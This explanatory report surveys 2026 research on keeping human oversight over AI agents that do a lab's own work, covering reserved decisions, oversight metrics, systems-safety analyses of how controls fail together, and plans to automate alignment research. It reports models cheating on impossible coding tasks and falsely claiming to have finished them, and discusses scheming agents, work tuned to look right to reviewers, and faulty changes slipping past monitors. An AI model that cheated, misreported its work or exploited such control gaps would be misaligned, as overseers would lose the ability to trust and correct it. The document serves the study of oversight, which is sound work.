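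The list of reserved decisions takes little effort to write and gives outsiders something definite to hold the lab to, especially if the lab must also report every case in which an agent made one of those decisions. People can approve a decision without really making it, so Pistillo and colleagues would also give them flawed proposals and count how many they override.

An executive who rejected every proposal would score 100% on that figure, so the lab should also count how many sound proposals she turns down. A lab makes few decisions of this size, which would make the estimate imprecise. If leaders overrode seven flawed proposals out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Rehearsals with realistic but invented proposals could supply more cases, though people may think harder in a rehearsal than at the end of a busy week.

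Most agents' work will never involve a reserved decision, so a lab also needs a rule for how closely to supervise that work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, an October 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND lists an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. They combine autonomy with access, meaning the computing power, training runs and evaluations an agent can use without asking. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips can do limited damage, but an automated researcher with its own supply of chips could influence how the next model learns and how the lab tests it.

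A lab could reduce the risk by letting an agent plan an entire line of research but requiring approval for every experiment, or by giving it plenty of chips but only for a narrowly defined task. Automation levels measure only autonomy, so two labs that both report 26% of their work at AL4 could be running very different risks.

### Metrics without a threshold

Chan and colleagues propose a broader set of 14 metrics, from benchmark scores to the number of researchers a lab employs. They think companies could most easily start tracking oversight with surveys of how staff use AI in high-stakes decisions, records of how researchers divide their time, and lists of what agents may do with and without approval.

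A list of non-delegable decisions would complement the lists of permissions. Any consequential action missing from all of them would be one that nobody had thought about. Records of researchers' time would show how many hours people spend on review, which a lab needs to know to estimate its oversight gap. However, the software that collects these records raises privacy concerns, and the hours don't show how well people reviewed.

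Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody knows what value of such a metric should make a lab stop. Chan and colleagues would read the metrics in combination. For example, it would be seriously concerning if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased. This is sensible advice for a lab that wants to assess itself, but one that wants to carry on can always find another explanation for the results. An audit with a fixed consequence is harder to explain away, even though its pass mark also depends on judgement.

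Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report them to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. These totals would show how fast automation is spreading, but they would not reveal which lab has the weakest oversight, the one a government most needs to find.

### How working controls can fail together

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long known that a system can fail even when each part works. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three of these engineers' methods to the coding agents of a composite AI lab. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, reconstructed the lab from public documents.

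The first check used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to see whether published safety frameworks assign every control task to somebody. Several tasks had no named owner, including pausing or restricting a model, reporting incidents and carrying out the catastrophic risk assessments that California requires. One named role could extend a model's deployment before an audit was complete, but the documents named nobody who could withdraw the model. The labs may well have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders can't hold anyone responsible for a task without knowing whose it is. A lab could fix this by publishing a page of names or job titles.

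Next they used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for commands that would be dangerous at the wrong moment. An order to stop an agent might arrive too late because the lab's procedure is slow or a warning is delayed. Wide monitoring doesn't prevent this. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, but its reviews can still arrive after the code is in use.

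The analysis came out in June 2026, and in September confusion over an automatic stop delayed OpenAI's staff by hours. Late stops are easy to predict, so the delay only modestly supports the method.

The last method looks for trouble that arises when everything works normally (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- The same pressure for speed leads people to loosen several controls slightly at once.
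- The lab switches to a new model while its monitors are still set up for the old one.
- Agents' code and tests fill the codebase until the agents' habits become the standard by which people judge later work.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation and then checks that the code fits it, when she should be judging the code for herself.

Small changes add up quickly in the first pattern. The lab in the earlier monitoring chain example caught 34% of problems. If each of the four steps became a tenth less effective, it would catch only 22%, although no single change would have looked reckless.

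The last two patterns could hide the faulty change to the scoring program. If agents had already sampled tests elsewhere in the codebase, one more sample would look normal, and a reviewer who had read the agent's explanation would expect the same accuracy in less time. A lab could have reviewers read the code and write down their doubts before they open the explanation, much as some analysts in Anthropic's experiment stated a preference before they heard the agent's.

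Carlucci and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Their documents describe how labs are supposed to operate, AI models suggested many of the scenarios, and the researchers chose not to rank the dangers by likelihood. The last method also assumes that no agent is trying to defeat the controls. A lab could repeat the exercise with its own records to see which patterns actually occur.

They also recommend that labs report how well controls are working over time. Reports could include, for instance, how many exceptions to agents' permissions exist, how old those exceptions are, and how much code agents produce compared with how much reviewers can check. The public would get summaries, and a designated auditor would see the full data.

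### Letting tested AI do the reviewing

People don't have a strong record as reviewers, though all of these proposals treat human oversight as worth preserving. They read perhaps one transcript in a million, and they mostly adopt the method their agent recommends. A lab could test an AI reviewer on thousands of transcripts with deliberately planted flaws, which it could never do with an engineer. If the AI caught more flaws than people did, also requiring a person's approval would slow the lab down and might add very little safety.

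The most ambitious version of this idea would hand alignment research over to agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan in order to criticise it. The plan draws on several earlier proposals, including Joshua Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (February 2025), but differs from each of them. A lab starts with agents it has confirmed are not scheming. It uses them to gather evidence that the next, slightly more capable generation is safe, and repeats this with each generation. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

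The lab would need a safety case at each step, as OpenAI had for its 20 September training run. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a strong enough safety case could one day make human oversight unnecessary. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone could build a trustworthy safety case for AI that reviews AI.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this will be hard even if no agent is deliberately sabotaging the research. Unlike proving a theorem, some tasks have no clear standard of success, and people misjudge some of these in systematic ways. One example is deciding what experiments on today's models imply about a more capable one. Agents trained on human approval will learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.

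Models from early 2026 gave some grounds for this worry. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Newer models may behave better, and these cases were fairly easy to detect. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about mistakes on tasks for which nobody has an answer key.

Correct research can also mislead a lab that combines it badly. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and its agents write ten papers on the question. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If all ten are reassuring and independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption that would make them all reassuring whether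 or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and another 90 papers based on the same assumption would hardly lower it. Someone who read all ten papers and found no error in any of them could still underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 90 if they treated the papers as independent.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. But a lab that wrongly judged a model safe might find out only after deploying it, when the model could already be doing serious harm or helping to assess its successor.

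The argument is convincing about the danger, but less so about how agents compare with people. Human researchers also share assumptions and approve of work that looks right. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to spot, but they haven't measured the difference. There is also evidence that agents can do useful safety research when the goal is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers worked on ten known failures, and 28 people with AI safety experience provided the human comparison. But public benchmarks or automated tools could measure success on all ten, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

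The case for relying on AI review is strongest where a lab can plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. For many kinds of bug, a lab could reasonably stop requiring people to read every change once an AI reviewer had outperformed them in repeated tests on realistic code. It would have to repeat the tests with each new model and have people keep checking a sample of changes. It couldn't rely on AI review in the same way to judge whether a new model is safe, because it has no past cases with known answers to test the reviewer on.

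Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to build partial substitutes. One is to have an agent hide errors in a body of research and see whether people with AI assistance can find them. Another is to give non-experts problems that experts can already judge. They also propose that agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so someone who reads only those can predict the conclusions of the rest. People could then check a manageable amount of work, and a comprehension audit could test whether they had understood it.

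If agents come to rely on arguments that no person can follow, every team that used those arguments would fail audits of that kind. The lab would then have to stop using the research or drop the requirement that people understand it. Bodkin and colleagues would want the lab to stop until it had a strong safety case, but agents would probably have written much of that case too.
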